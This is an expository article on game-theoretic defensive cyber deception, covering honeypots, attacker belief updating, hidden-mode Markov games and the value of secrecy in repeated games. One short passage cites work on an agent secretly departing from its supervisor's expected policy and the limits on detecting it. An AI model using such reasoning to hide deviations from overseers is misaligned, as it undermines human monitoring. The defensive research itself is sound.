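# Hidden game modes: how a defender can keep an attacker unsure which system it faces

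## What it means to hide which game is being played

A hidden game mode is a system configuration that the defender has chosen and the attacker cannot observe. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and its main worked application is computer security. A company can run a machine as an ordinary server or as a trap, swap its operating system, or rearrange its network. Each configuration, or mode, has its own payoffs and its own rules for what follows from an action, so the two sides are playing one of several games, and only the defender knows which. Work on this in security is fairly recent. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) covers 24 articles, none published before 2008.

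Suppose an attacker has broken into a company's network and reached a server. The server may be a production machine, which does the company's real work and holds its records, or a honeypot, a decoy with no productive use, kept to attract, delay or study attackers. The attacker can attack the server or withdraw. Attacking the production machine yields records, while attacking the honeypot wastes hours and shows the company's analysts how the attacker works. Pawlick (2018) uses this case, which companies do face, as a running example in the conference tutorial *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent a year on trials of such tools, with positive results so far and a warning that users should prepare for serious risks.

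### Player and configurator

Some invented numbers make the case easier to follow. Let these be the attacker's payoffs:

| | Attack | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Production server | +10 | 0 |
| Honeypot | −5 | 0 |

If the defender's payoff is always the exact opposite of the attacker's (−10 where the attacker has +10, for example), the game is zero-sum. Real conflicts are rarely zero-sum, and much of the theory doesn't require them to be. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, assume only that in each mode the attacker does better by guessing the mode correctly and the defender does better when the attacker guesses wrong.

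Yang and Zhu (2025) write in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* that the defender "acts not only as a player but also as a system configurator". As configurator, the defender decides whether a production machine or a honeypot sits at a given address. As player, it decides whether to watch an attacker who is already inside, tighten access, or throw the attacker out.

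In a model by Horák and colleagues (2017), described in the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, the defender wants to learn from an attacker in the network and has to decide how long to let it stay. The best policy is to keep the attacker in while it is confident that nobody has noticed it, and to eject it otherwise.

The two jobs can conflict. A company that ejects attackers from production servers at once but lets them roam in honeypots reveals the mode within minutes, however carefully it disguised the machines.

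### Belief, and why uncertainty pays

An attacker that does not know the mode has to act on its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible modes. Its initial belief is called the prior. If the attacker assigns probability *p* to the production server, an attack is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 on average, while withdrawing is worth 0. So a rational attacker attacks when *p* is above one third and withdraws when it is below.

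Now suppose that half of the servers in the network are honeypots and that the attacker knows this proportion. Attacking is worth 2.5 on average, so it attacks. If it could see the mode, it would attack only the production servers and average 5. Not knowing the mode halves its payoff, even though it reasons correctly and holds no false belief, because it must choose one action for two environments that call for different ones. The effect is stronger with four honeypots for every production server, because the attacker then leaves every machine alone, including the real ones, and gives up the average of 2 it would have gained with full knowledge.

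This depends on the payoffs. If attacking a honeypot cost the attacker nothing, it would attack everything, informed or not, and secrecy would be worth nothing to the defender. The modes have to differ in what the attacker ought to do. (How much secrecy is worth in general, and the proof, come later.)

Attackers also observe a server before deciding whether to attack it. In Pawlick's version of the case, a server can appear active, with incoming traffic, mouse movements and icons on the desktop, or inactive. Suppose 80% of production servers look active and the company makes 40% of its honeypots look active too. The attacker uses Bayes' rule to revise its belief, multiplying the prior probability of each mode by the probability of the observation in that mode, then dividing by the sum of these products over all modes. The probability that a server that looks active is a production machine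 is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or two thirds. For a server that looks inactive, it is one quarter. The attacker now attacks active-looking servers and skips the others, which raises its average payoff from 2.5 to 3.

Some leakage of this kind is hard to avoid. Honeypots often run on virtual machines, and Pawlick and colleagues note that attackers have built tools to detect these machines. In a related model, Pawlick and Zhu (*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security*, 2017) found that the ability to gather evidence always helps the uninformed side and sometimes also helps the deceiver. Evidence could not help both sides in a zero-sum game, where the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

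### Strategies, value and commitment

So far the share of honeypots has been taken as given. Now suppose the company owns one production server and one honeypot and chooses which of two addresses to put each at, and the attacker has time to attack only one address. If the company always puts the production server at the first address, an attacker that finds this out collects 10 every time. If the company tosses a coin to decide, attacking either address is worth 2.5 to the attacker on average. Choosing by fixed odds like this is called a mixed strategy. If the odds were 60 to 40, the attacker would attack the address more likely to hold the production server and collect 4 on average.

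By tossing a coin, the defender guarantees itself an average payoff of −2.5 whatever the attacker does. The attacker can likewise guarantee itself an average of 2.5 by tossing its own coin. So the value of this zero-sum game, the highest average payoff the defender can guarantee, is −2.5. The two coin tosses also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best reply to the other.

In practice attackers scout, so a defender should assume they will learn its habits. Game theorists model this as commitment, where the defender fixes a policy first and the attacker learns it and picks its best reply. Such games are called Stackelberg games, after the economist who described them in 1934. In a model by Sengupta and colleagues (2018), covered in the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, a cloud operator has too few intrusion detectors for all its machines and places them at random. The attacker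 knows the odds of each placement but not the placement itself. In the two-address game, knowing that the defender tosses a coin does not help the attacker, who is still held to 2.5. The defender only has to hide the result of the toss, which is much easier to keep secret than the method and easier to change.

When the attacker observes something before acting, the equilibrium must also specify beliefs. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best replies at every stage, together with beliefs that follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player responds. Pawlick and colleagues show that their signalling model has no perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the message completely reveals the mode. Suppose every production server looked active and every honeypot looked inactive. Attackers would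 attack only the machines that looked active, so a company with a production server would do better to make it look inactive, and the pattern would not last. This argument assumes that disguise has no cost. Çeker and colleagues (2016), also in the survey, added a cost for disguise and found that fully revealing equilibria then exist for some values of the costs and payoffs.

### Three states of the attacker's mind

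"Keeping the attacker in the dark" can mean at least three things, which the literature often conflates. The attacker may be unsure which of several known modes it faces, confident in the wrong one, or unaware that there is more than one.

The survey by Pawlick and colleagues uses two terms from biology to distinguish two kinds of deception. Crypsis prevents a true belief, as when an animal blends into the background, while mimesis creates a specific false one. The U.S. Army's February 2019 field manual on deception similarly distinguishes ambiguity-increasing deception, which gives the enemy several plausible courses of action to worry about, from ambiguity-decreasing deception, which leaves the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". The manual recommends increasing ambiguity against indecisive and risk-averse opponents, and creating false certainty in strong-minded commanders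 who accept risk.

Uncertainty requires the weakest assumptions, because it can work even against an attacker who knows every mode, knows how often the defender uses each, and updates its beliefs perfectly. In the half-and-half network above, it halved such an attacker's gains.

Giving an attacker false confidence takes more than keeping it unsure. An attacker that starts with the right prior and updates it soundly can be wrong about a particular server, but it cannot be wrong more often than it expects. In the example, it gave each active server a two-thirds probability of being a production machine, and two thirds of them were. A defender can make attackers 95% sure and mostly mistaken only if they start from the wrong odds, don't know the defender's policy, or misread evidence. Hypergames, in which the players have different pictures of the game, are one way to model this. The Army manual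 makes much the same point from experience: ambiguity-decreasing deceptions are harder to plan because they require comprehensive information about how the enemy gathers and processes intelligence.

False confidence can also wear off quickly. If an attacker is 95% sure it has reached a production server and then finds a clue ten times more likely to appear on a honeypot, its odds in favor of a production server fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and it still attacks. After a second, independent clue of the same strength, its belief in the production server falls to about 16%, and it withdraws.

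Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the economic literature, defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An attacker that is unaware of honeypots has never thought of them, so it hasn't judged how likely they are.

Standard models of knowledge cannot represent an attacker who is unaware that honeypots exist. Such a model lists every possible state of the world and describes a player's knowledge by which states the player can rule out. Schipper sets out a short proof, from Dekel and colleagues (1998), that nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything. Suppose an attacker is unaware of honeypots. It surely does not know, in any state of the model, that it is unaware of them. Players in these models know whatever holds in every state, so the attacker knows that it does not know of its own unawareness. But someone unaware of honeypots should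 also be unaware of that unawareness, and being unaware of something includes not knowing that one does not know it. These assumptions contradict each other. A richer model avoids the contradiction by using several lists of states, some coarser than others.

Treating an attacker that is unaware of honeypots as if it gave them a probability of zero can fail once the attacker learns that they exist. *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (Li, 2007) uses the example of Alex, who bets on balls from an urn without realising that some are red. At first Alex bets just like someone who has considered red and dismissed it, but the two can differ once Alex finds out about red. If Alex is colour-blind, some of the balls that looked black were red all along, and the old estimate for black was really an estimate for both. Similarly, an attacker that first hears of honeypots may have to reconsider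 everything it learned from earlier machines. An attacker that had considered honeypots and given them a probability of exactly zero would never change its mind under plain Bayes' rule, because zero times anything is zero.

Yang and Zhu call their attacker "unaware" of the mode, but it holds a belief over all the modes and updates that belief by Bayes' rule. Their results are therefore about attackers that are unsure of the mode or, if the prior is lopsided, confident about it.

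For a defender, unawareness is also the most fragile of the three, since a single news story or a chat with a colleague can end it. Most organisations still seem to want to protect it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports from the NCSC trials that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their use of deception tools. It also mentions evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company runs honeypots. A company that discloses its use of deception replaces any unawareness with uncertainty, which may well serve it better.

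### Changing the system and changing its appearance

A defender can change what a system is, or only what it looks like. Moving target defence changes the system's real configuration over time, so what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, point out that this involves no false information, whereas deception alters the attacker's perception. Their example of deception is a machine that runs one operating system and reports another.

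One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the same attack would have a different result. An exploit written for Windows fails on a Unix machine, even if the machine's banner (the text a server sends to identify itself) reads "Windows". The false banner changes only what the attacker believes, and therefore what it tries. If the company actually moves the machine to Windows overnight, an exploit that failed yesterday may work today.

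Changing how a system appears is easier than changing the system itself, but Zhu and colleagues observe that attackers can easily check most false information about computer systems by trying it out, so it cannot fool them for long. Real changes survive that check. Many defences combine real differences with disguise. For example, a production server and a honeypot are different systems, but the defender disguises them so that attackers observe the same configuration. Because of this overlap, researchers have never agreed on the boundary between moving target defence and deception. Some count moving target defence as a kind of deception, others count deception as a kind of moving target defence, and the survey by Pawlick and colleagues classifies moving target defence as a form of crypsis.

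The difference matters when modeling deception. The case study by Yang and Zhu has three modes (no deception, a banner with misinformation, and fake data paths), each with its own odds that a step of the attack succeeds. Against an undefended step, an attacker that responds correctly succeeds with probability 0.8 under no deception and 0.7 under a false banner. It is hard to see why the banner would lower the odds for an attacker that already knows it is false, unless the lower figure accounts for time lost in checking. The banner should work mainly by changing what the attacker believes, so a model that also includes it in the odds of success risks counting its effect twice.

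## Describing the system as a game with hidden modes

An intrusion usually takes many steps, and the attacker learns something about the system from each step that works or fails. The payoff table for the production server and the honeypot omits this learning because the attacker there decides only once. Yang and Zhu model the whole intrusion as a family of Markov games, one for each mode θ. In a Markov game, the players act in stages, and the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the players' current actions. The games in the family share the same players, states and actions, but differ in how likely an action is to succeed and in its payoff.

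### The parts of the model

The case study by Yang and Zhu follows an attacker through a software company's network, from a public web server to the company's critical asset.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the case study |
|---|---|---|
| θ | the mode | 0 for no deception, 1 for a false banner, 2 for fake data paths |
| s | the state, which both players see | the attacker's position: web server, IT, finance or HR, developers' site, critical asset |
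| d, a | the defender's and the attacker's action | an effort of type 0, 1 or 2, each suited to the mode with the same number |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state, both actions and the mode | in mode 0, a suitable attack advances with probability 0.8, or 0.3 if the defence is suitable too |
| r_D, r_A | the players' rewards for one stage | the defender gets 10 if only its own effort suits the mode, 5 if both efforts do, and at most 1 otherwise; the attacker gets the opposite |
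| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | the weight of later rewards against earlier ones |
| k, K | the current stage and the last one | the attacker stays for 5, 10 or 20 stages |

The defender knows the mode as well as the state, so its policy π_D(d | s, θ), the probability of action d, can vary with the mode. The attacker sees only the state, so its policy π_A(a | s) must be the same in every mode. The defender maximises its expected total reward in the actual mode, while the attacker maximises an average over all the modes, weighted by its belief b(θ) in each.

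Fixing a last stage avoids a difficulty with very long games. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller*, a 2008 paper, cites an example by Sorin (1984) in which the players face one of two Markov games and only one player knows which. The example has no uniform value, meaning no single average payoff that both players can come close to securing in every sufficiently long game. Vieille, Solan and Rosenberg, in *Stochastic Games with a Single Controller and Incomplete Information*, proved that a zero-sum game of this kind has a value if the informed player controls the transitions between states. If the uninformed player controls them, the most one player can guarantee may be less than the lowest payoff the other can hold that player to. In the company network both players influence the transitions, but a zero-sum game with finitely many stages, states and actions always has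 a value.

### How the attacker learns the mode

Suppose the attacker is in state s with belief b and then finds itself in state s′. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs the probability of that move in each mode. Yang and Zhu take every pair of actions the players might have chosen, multiply the probability of the pair by the probability that it leads to s′, and add up the results:

P(s′ | s, θ) = Σ π_D(d | s, θ) · π_A(a | s) · T(s′ | s, d, a, θ), summed over all d and a.

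The new belief is then:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(s′ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ″) · P(s′ | s, θ″), summed over all modes θ″.

In a constructed example, an attack step succeeds with probability 0.8 in an ordinary mode and 0.3 in a decoy mode, and the attacker initially considers the two modes equally likely. The step therefore fails with probability 0.2 in the ordinary mode and 0.7 in the decoy mode. After one failure, the probability the attacker assigns to the decoy mode rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. After two failures, it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04), or about 0.92. If the first attempt had succeeded, it would have fallen to about 0.27.

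Yang and Zhu use this averaged update for planning. For the live phase they switch to an update in which the attacker has seen both actions:

b′(θ) is proportional to b(θ) · π_D(d | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, d, a, θ).

The attacker's own policy drops out, because it is the same in every mode.

The two versions can lead the attacker to quite different beliefs. Suppose hardening a step on the ordinary server cuts the attacker's success rate there from 0.8 to 0.3, and the defender does this half the time. In the decoy, the defender pretends to harden the step equally often, but the success rate is always 0.3. If the attacker cannot see the defender's action, a failure could mean either a decoy or a hardened step, so its belief that it faces the decoy rises only from 0.5 to 0.61. If it can see the action, a failure on an unhardened step raises that belief to 0.78, while a failure on a hardened one leaves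 it at 0.5.

On average, an attacker who sees more learns at least as fast. A defender that plans with the averaged update will therefore tend to overestimate how long the mode stays hidden from an attacker who can see the defender's actions. The averaged update also treats the attacker as if it had forgotten its own last move. For most intrusions, a realistic formula would probably treat the attacker's action as known and average over the defender's.

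Both updates come from *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019), which models attackers who pose as legitimate users and weak defenders who pose as sophisticated ones. Huang and Zhu treat the averaged version as an approximation that saves memory and computing time. With three actions per player, there are nine possible action pairs at each stage and almost 3.5 billion possible histories after ten stages, while the company network still has only five states.

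When the attacker sees the actions, the update is easier to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the decoy. Each stage adds two terms to the log-odds:

ln [π_D(d | s, decoy) / π_D(d | s, ordinary)] + ln [T(s′ | s, d, a, decoy) / T(s′ | s, d, a, ordinary)].

The first term comes from the defender's behaviour, and the defender can remove it by acting with the same probabilities in both modes, which game theorists call non-revealing play. The second term comes from the system and remains as long as the modes respond differently to the same actions.

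In much of the older theory, state transitions do not reveal the hidden type. In *Discounted semi-Markov games with incomplete information on one side* (Chen, Guo and Liao, 2021), the type changes the payoffs but not the transitions, and the uninformed player sees every action, so only the informed player's choices can reveal the type. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) notes that in nearly all the related work it discusses, the less-informed player has no information about the state and sees only the other player's actions. In Yang and Zhu's planning model, by contrast, the attacker sees the state but not the defender's actions. Results on keeping a secret through non-revealing play should therefore be applied with care here, because a decoy that resists attacks differently from a real server reveals its mode even if the defender never intervenes.

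### Two windows of superiority

To measure how long a deception lasts, Yang and Zhu define two windows of superiority, each a run of stages from k₁ to k₂. In a window of belief superiority, the attacker's belief in the true mode stays at or below a threshold η. In a window of uncertainty superiority, the entropy of the attacker's belief stays at or above a threshold ζ. Entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) ln b(θ), measures how evenly the attacker spreads its belief over the modes. It is zero when the attacker is certain of the mode and, with two modes, at most ln 2 (about 0.69). An earlier version of the model, in *When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025), has only the belief window.

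The belief window can stay open even after the deception has failed. Suppose the system is in the false-banner mode, and the attacker assigns probability 0.3 to that mode, 0.6 to fake data paths and 0.1 to no deception. With η at 0.5, the defender still has belief superiority, yet the attacker is 90% sure that it is being deceived. The window is also open both for an attacker that gives the true mode probability 0.45 and for one that gives it 0.01, although the second will need far more evidence to change its mind.

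Entropy has the opposite weakness. An attacker that is 95% sure of the mode has an entropy of only 0.20 whether it is right or wrong, so a threshold of 0.5 would count a loss of superiority even when the defender has successfully misled the attacker. The uncertainty window suits a defender that wants to keep the attacker hesitating, while the belief window suits one that is also content for the attacker to be confident in the wrong mode.

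Neither definition includes payoffs. In the honeypot example, the attacker attacks whenever its belief that it faces the production server is above one third, so a change in that belief from 0.4 to 0.9 does not affect its action. For a defender who cares about results, a better measure might be the number of consecutive stages in which the attacker's belief leads it to act as the defender wants.

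The length of a window is also random, because the belief depends on which steps fail. In the constructed example, with the decoy active and η at 0.8, the belief window is certain to be open after one attempt. The chance that it has stayed open is 51% after two attempts and 22% after three. Comparing deception techniques by window length therefore means comparing distributions.

When planning changes of mode, Yang and Zhu count the defender's reward at each stage only until the attacker works out the mode. This is harmless in their case study, where those rewards are never negative. In a network where the defender can lose something at each stage, the same rule would ignore any losses after the attacker worked out the mode.

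### Obstruction and exposure

A window closes faster when the modes behave more differently. In the constructed example, each failure adds ln(0.7/0.2), about 1.25, to the log-odds in favour of the decoy, and each success subtracts ln(0.8/0.3), about 0.98. In the decoy, 70% of attempts fail, so the log-odds rise by 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.98, or about 0.58, per step on average. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, given here in nats because the logarithms are natural.

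An attacker who starts at even odds reaches a belief of 0.8 when the log-odds reach ln 4, or about 1.39. At 0.58 nats per step, this takes roughly 2.4 steps. The actual average is about 3.6, because attempts come in whole numbers and the last one usually carries the belief well past 0.8. For a decoy with a success rate of 0.7, the same calculation gives about 49 steps, and allowing for this overshoot adds only a few more.

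The table shows the simple calculation for five possible decoys. The last column is the number of steps times the gap between the decoy's success rate and the ordinary rate of 0.8.

| Success rate in the decoy | Evidence per step (nats) | Steps to a belief of 0.8 | Successes prevented by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.583 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
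| 0.1 | 1.146 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The more a mode obstructs the attacker, the sooner the attacker can recognise it. When the modes' success rates differ only slightly, the evidence grows roughly with the square of the difference, while the obstruction grows in proportion to it. A milder decoy therefore prevents more successes before the attacker recognises it, but only if the attacker stays long enough. The decoy with a success rate of 0.7 takes about 12 steps to prevent as many successes as the decoy with a rate of 0.3 prevents before the attacker recognises it. If intruders typically leave or get caught within five steps, the 0.3 decoy is the better choice, even if it achieves nothing once the attacker recognises it.

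Making the decoy easier than the real server doesn't help, since a success rate of 0.9 would expose it in about 38 steps. A much harder decoy also makes the real server easier to recognise. If the success rate is 0.8 on the real server and 0.3 on the decoy, an attacker on the real server gains about 0.53 nats of evidence per step that it is real, and two early successes leave the attacker 88% sure of this.

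The defender's own actions can make the decoy harder to tell apart from the ordinary server. In the version with hardening, an attacker that cannot see these actions gains only 0.13 nats per step in the decoy and needs about 11 steps to reach 0.8. An attacker that can see them gains 0.29 nats per step and needs about 5 steps. But hiding the decoy this way requires defending the ordinary server half the time, which takes effort and may get in the way of legitimate users.

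These figures assume an attacker that uses Bayes' rule with a known prior. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) gives a more general limit for an agent that secretly departs from the policy its supervisor expects. The supervisor compares how likely the observed path is under each policy. The expected evidence again adds up stage by stage, and its total is a Kullback-Leibler divergence D. Whatever rule the supervisor uses, its false alarm and missed detection rates sum to at least ½e^(−D).

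For the decoys, the limit after five attempts is 0.43 when the success rate is 0.7 and 0.03 when it is 0.3. The best possible rule has error rates that add up to more than this, 0.79 and 0.22 respectively, compared with 1 for blind guessing. Hardly anyone could therefore identify the gentle decoy reliably after five attempts, whatever their prior.

*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) treats the trade-off as an optimisation problem in which the deceiver minimises its expected cost plus a weight λ times the divergence. In the constructed example, suppose each success by the attacker adds 1 to the defender's cost and each nat of evidence adds λ. The best success rate for the decoy then has odds of 4e^(−1/λ), so the rate is 0.60 when λ is 1 and 0.35 when λ is 0.5. A defender that expects long visits should choose a larger λ, because it has more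 to lose from early exposure.

### What the designer has to specify

The designer has to decide which modes to list, what the attacker can observe, and what prior the attacker starts with. Mistakes in these choices have different effects, but the defender never sees the attacker's belief and has to detect them from the attacker's actions, such as when it gives up on a machine.

A mode belongs on the list if it changes what the attacker ought to do or what it is likely to see. If two modes have the same transitions and the defender behaves identically in both, the attacker cannot tell them apart from experience, and if they also call for the same attack, the designer can merge them. Leaving out a mode is a more serious mistake than listing a redundant one. Suppose the list contains only success rates of 0.8 for an ordinary server and 0.3 for a decoy, but the actual decoy lets 60% of attempts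 succeed. An attacker that reasons from this list will gain an average of 0.09 nats of evidence against a decoy at each step, and will slowly become convinced that it is on an ordinary server. The defender might welcome that, but the defender's forecasts would be wrong. The defender could detect the mistake from the decoy's logs, because the success rate there would match neither figure on the list.

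Events that the model rules out cause a different problem, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. In the version with observed actions, Huang and Zhu reset the belief to the prior when this happens. An attacker that was 92% sure of a decoy would return to even odds after one such event, which seems unlikely for a real person. Giving rare events a small positive probability in every mode avoids the reset.

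The list of observations should include everything that differs between modes, including the rewards. In Yang and Zhu's case study, the attacker loses exactly 5 only when its effort suits the mode, so an attacker that saw its own score could infer the mode immediately. Their belief update leaves out rewards, which in effect assumes that the attacker cannot yet tell what its actions have earned. Huang and Zhu instead add random noise to the rewards to stop players from inferring the other side's type. Timing can matter too. Chen and colleagues draw each stage's random duration from the same distribution for every type of game. If a decoy answers more slowly than a real server, however, the model has to include the delay as another clue.

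Huang and Zhu suggest basing the prior on past experience with the other player, or using equal probabilities if there is none. An attacker that starts with equal probabilities needs about 2.4 steps to reach a belief of 0.8 that it faces a decoy if the decoy is harsh, and about 49 if it is gentle. An attacker that expects one server in ten to be a decoy needs about 6 and 127 steps. Attackers with the same prior can also differ in how much belief they need before they act. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) proposes that an attacker engages a target when its belief that the target is worth exploiting exceeds its scepticism. When attackers hold back, a designer may therefore find it hard to tell whether they expected decoys from the start or are cautious by temperament.

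Running decoys of different strengths can help to distinguish a wrong prior from an overlooked clue. A wrong prior changes how much evidence an attacker needs, so it changes the time to exposure by about the same factor in every decoy. An overlooked clue adds evidence at each step, which shortens that time most in decoys that otherwise provide little evidence per step. A clue worth 0.05 nats per step would reduce the harsh decoy's time to exposure only from 2.4 steps to 2.2, but would reduce the gentle decoy's from 49 steps to about 18.

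## Working out what hiding the mode is worth

A defender that acts differently in each mode benefits from knowing the mode, but its actions reveal the mode to the attacker. If it instead acts the same way in every mode, which is called non-revealing play, the mode stays hidden but the defender makes no use of what it knows. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the best compromise for zero-sum games that the same two players repeat many times, and their theorem gives the value of secrecy in those games.

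According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), between 1965 and 1968 they and Richard Stearns studied disarmament negotiations, in which a country may not know what weapons the other side has. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid for the work. Neither side in the disarmament problem knew what its own payoff would be, according to a synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's. The main worry, as described in Forges's *Games with incomplete information* (2019), was that US forces would reveal their information by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run.

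The first of their reports, reprinted as Aumann (2025), *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, has separate sections on a player who cannot benefit from its information in the long run, one who should disclose it, and one who should disclose part of it. Hidden modes can lead to any of these, and a designer can tell which one applies by drawing a single curve.

### Acting as if the mode were unknown

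In Aumann and Maschler's model, the mode is drawn at random at the start. Both sides know the odds, but only the defender learns the result. They then play the same payoff table every round. Each side sees the other's move in every round, but the attacker does not see the payoffs. Both care about the average payoff over a very long run.

For example, a company might have two servers and one silent alarm, which is on server 1 in mode A and on server 2 in mode B. Every day the company's only analyst watches one server and the attacker attacks one. The company scores 1 if they both choose the server with the alarm, and 0 otherwise. Each cell below gives the company's payoff in mode A and then in mode B.

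| | Attack server 1 | Attack server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch server 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Watch server 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The numbers in this alarm game and the next two games come from Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018), but the servers are only an illustration.

Let *p* be the probability of mode A. If the analyst's schedule does not depend on the mode, only the average of the two payoff tables matters. This average table has *p* in the top left cell, 1 − *p* in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The company's best schedule is to watch server 1 with probability 1 − *p*, because both attacks then give the company the same average payoff, *p*(1 − *p*). The value of this averaged game, written u(*p*), is the most the defender can guarantee without using its knowledge of the mode. In the alarm game, u(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at even odds.

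On a single day the company can do better by having the analyst watch the server with the alarm. At even odds, an attacker with no clue attacks that server half the time, so the company averages 1/2. But the attacker sees where the analyst sat, so from the second day it attacks the other server and the company scores 0. Over a long game the company does better with a daily coin toss, which averages 1/4 every day.

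### The curve above the curve

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is cav u(*p*), the concave envelope of u, which is the smallest concave function that is never below u. With two modes, it is like a string pulled tight over the graph of u, following the graph where it arches upward and running straight across any dip.

In the alarm game u is a single arch, so the string follows it everywhere and cav u = u. The company should therefore hide the mode completely. In the long run, knowing where the alarm is gives the company no advantage beyond what it already gets from the attacker not knowing.

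Changing the sign of every payoff reverses the advice. Suppose that server 1 is flawed in mode A and server 2 in mode B, and that the company must store each day's records on one of them. It loses 1 if the attacker attacks the flawed server while the records are on it. A company that ignored the mode when choosing would lose *p*(1 − *p*) a day on average, so u(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). This curve falls from 0 at one end to −1/4 in the middle and rises back to 0 at the other end, and the string runs straight across at 0. The company gets 0 by keeping its records on the sound server every day. This reveals which server is flawed, but the attacker gains nothing by attacking it because the records are never there.

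The third game calls for something in between. One of the company's two servers is a honeypot. It is server 1 in mode A and server 2 in mode B. The company gains 4 if the attacker attacks the honeypot and 0 if it attacks the real server. The attacker can also attack the gateway in front of the servers. The gateway has two settings, and the company gains 2 from an attack on it if the setting suits the mode and loses 2 if it does not.

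| | Attack server 1 | Attack server 2 | Attack the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / −2 |
| Setting 2 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | −2 / 2 |

At even odds, a company that chooses the setting without regard to the layout gets 0, because the attacker goes for the gateway. A company that always uses the suitable setting also gets 0 in the long run, because the attacker learns from the setting which server is real. For other odds, u(*p*) is the smallest of 4*p*, 4(1 − *p*) and |4*p* − 2|. Its graph peaks at height 1 at *p* = 1/4 and *p* = 3/4 and dips to 0 between them. The string runs from peak to peak, so cav u(1/2) = 1.

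At even odds, the three games compare as follows.

| Game | Value of a single round | Long run, mode revealed | Long run, mode fully hidden | Long-run value, cav u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Records | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Gateway | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The worth of secrecy is the gap between cav u(*p*) and what the defender would get on average if the attacker always knew the mode. At even odds, it is 1/4 in the alarm game, 0 in the records game and 1 in the gateway game. It is never negative, because a concave curve never lies below the straight line between its ends. The gap between cav u(*p*) and u(*p*) measures how much the defender gains by letting its knowledge of the mode influence its actions.

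The production server and honeypot in the opening example fit the same scheme, provided the attacker does not find out what its attacks achieved. The company has no action to choose after setting the mode, and its payoff is u(*p*) = −max(0, 15*p* − 5), where *p* is the probability of a production server. This curve is already concave. An attacker who knew the mode would take 10*p* on average, so secrecy is worth 10*p* when *p* is below one third and 5(1 − *p*) when it is above. Secrecy is worth the most, about 3.3, when *p* is one third, which is the attacker's threshold for attacking.

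### Building a signal that reveals just enough

To get a payoff of 1 in the gateway game, the company has to move the attacker's belief from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4. It can do this by picking the suitable gateway setting with probability 3/4 and the unsuitable one with probability 1/4 on the first day, then keeping whichever it picked for the rest of the game.

By Bayes' rule, an attacker that sees setting 1 gives mode A a probability of 3/4. Attacking server 1 would then give the company 3 on average, and attacking server 2 or the gateway would give it 1. Setting 2 leads to the same payoffs with the modes and servers swapped. The company therefore gets at least 1 on average, whatever the attacker does. The attacker learns nothing more after the first day, because the setting never changes.

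The same construction works for any beliefs that average out to the prior. Suppose the defender wants the attacker to end up with belief *p*ₛ with probability λₛ, for several signals *s*, and that these beliefs, weighted by the λₛ, average to *p*. In mode θ it should send signal *s* with probability

λₛ · *p*ₛ(θ) / *p*(θ).

Game theorists call this the splitting lemma. If the prior for mode A in the gateway game is 0.4, the belief has to rise to 3/4 with probability 0.3 and fall to 1/4 with probability 0.7. The formula then gives setting 1 a probability of 0.5625 in mode A and 0.125 in mode B. The company still gets 1, compared with u(0.4) = 0.4 under complete secrecy.

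In the model, the defender can use its early actions as a code because a day or a week of signalling has no effect on a long-run average. Over a shorter period, signalling can leave the defender worse off, so it helps if, as with the gateway, the signalling action is also the one the defender wants to repeat afterwards.

### Why the defender cannot get more

The splitting lemma gives half of the proof. The defender can guarantee u at any belief it creates, and it can create any set of beliefs that averages to the prior. It can therefore guarantee any payoff on a line segment between two points on the graph of u, and cav u(*p*) is the highest such payoff at *p*. With more than two modes, the same argument uses planes instead of lines.

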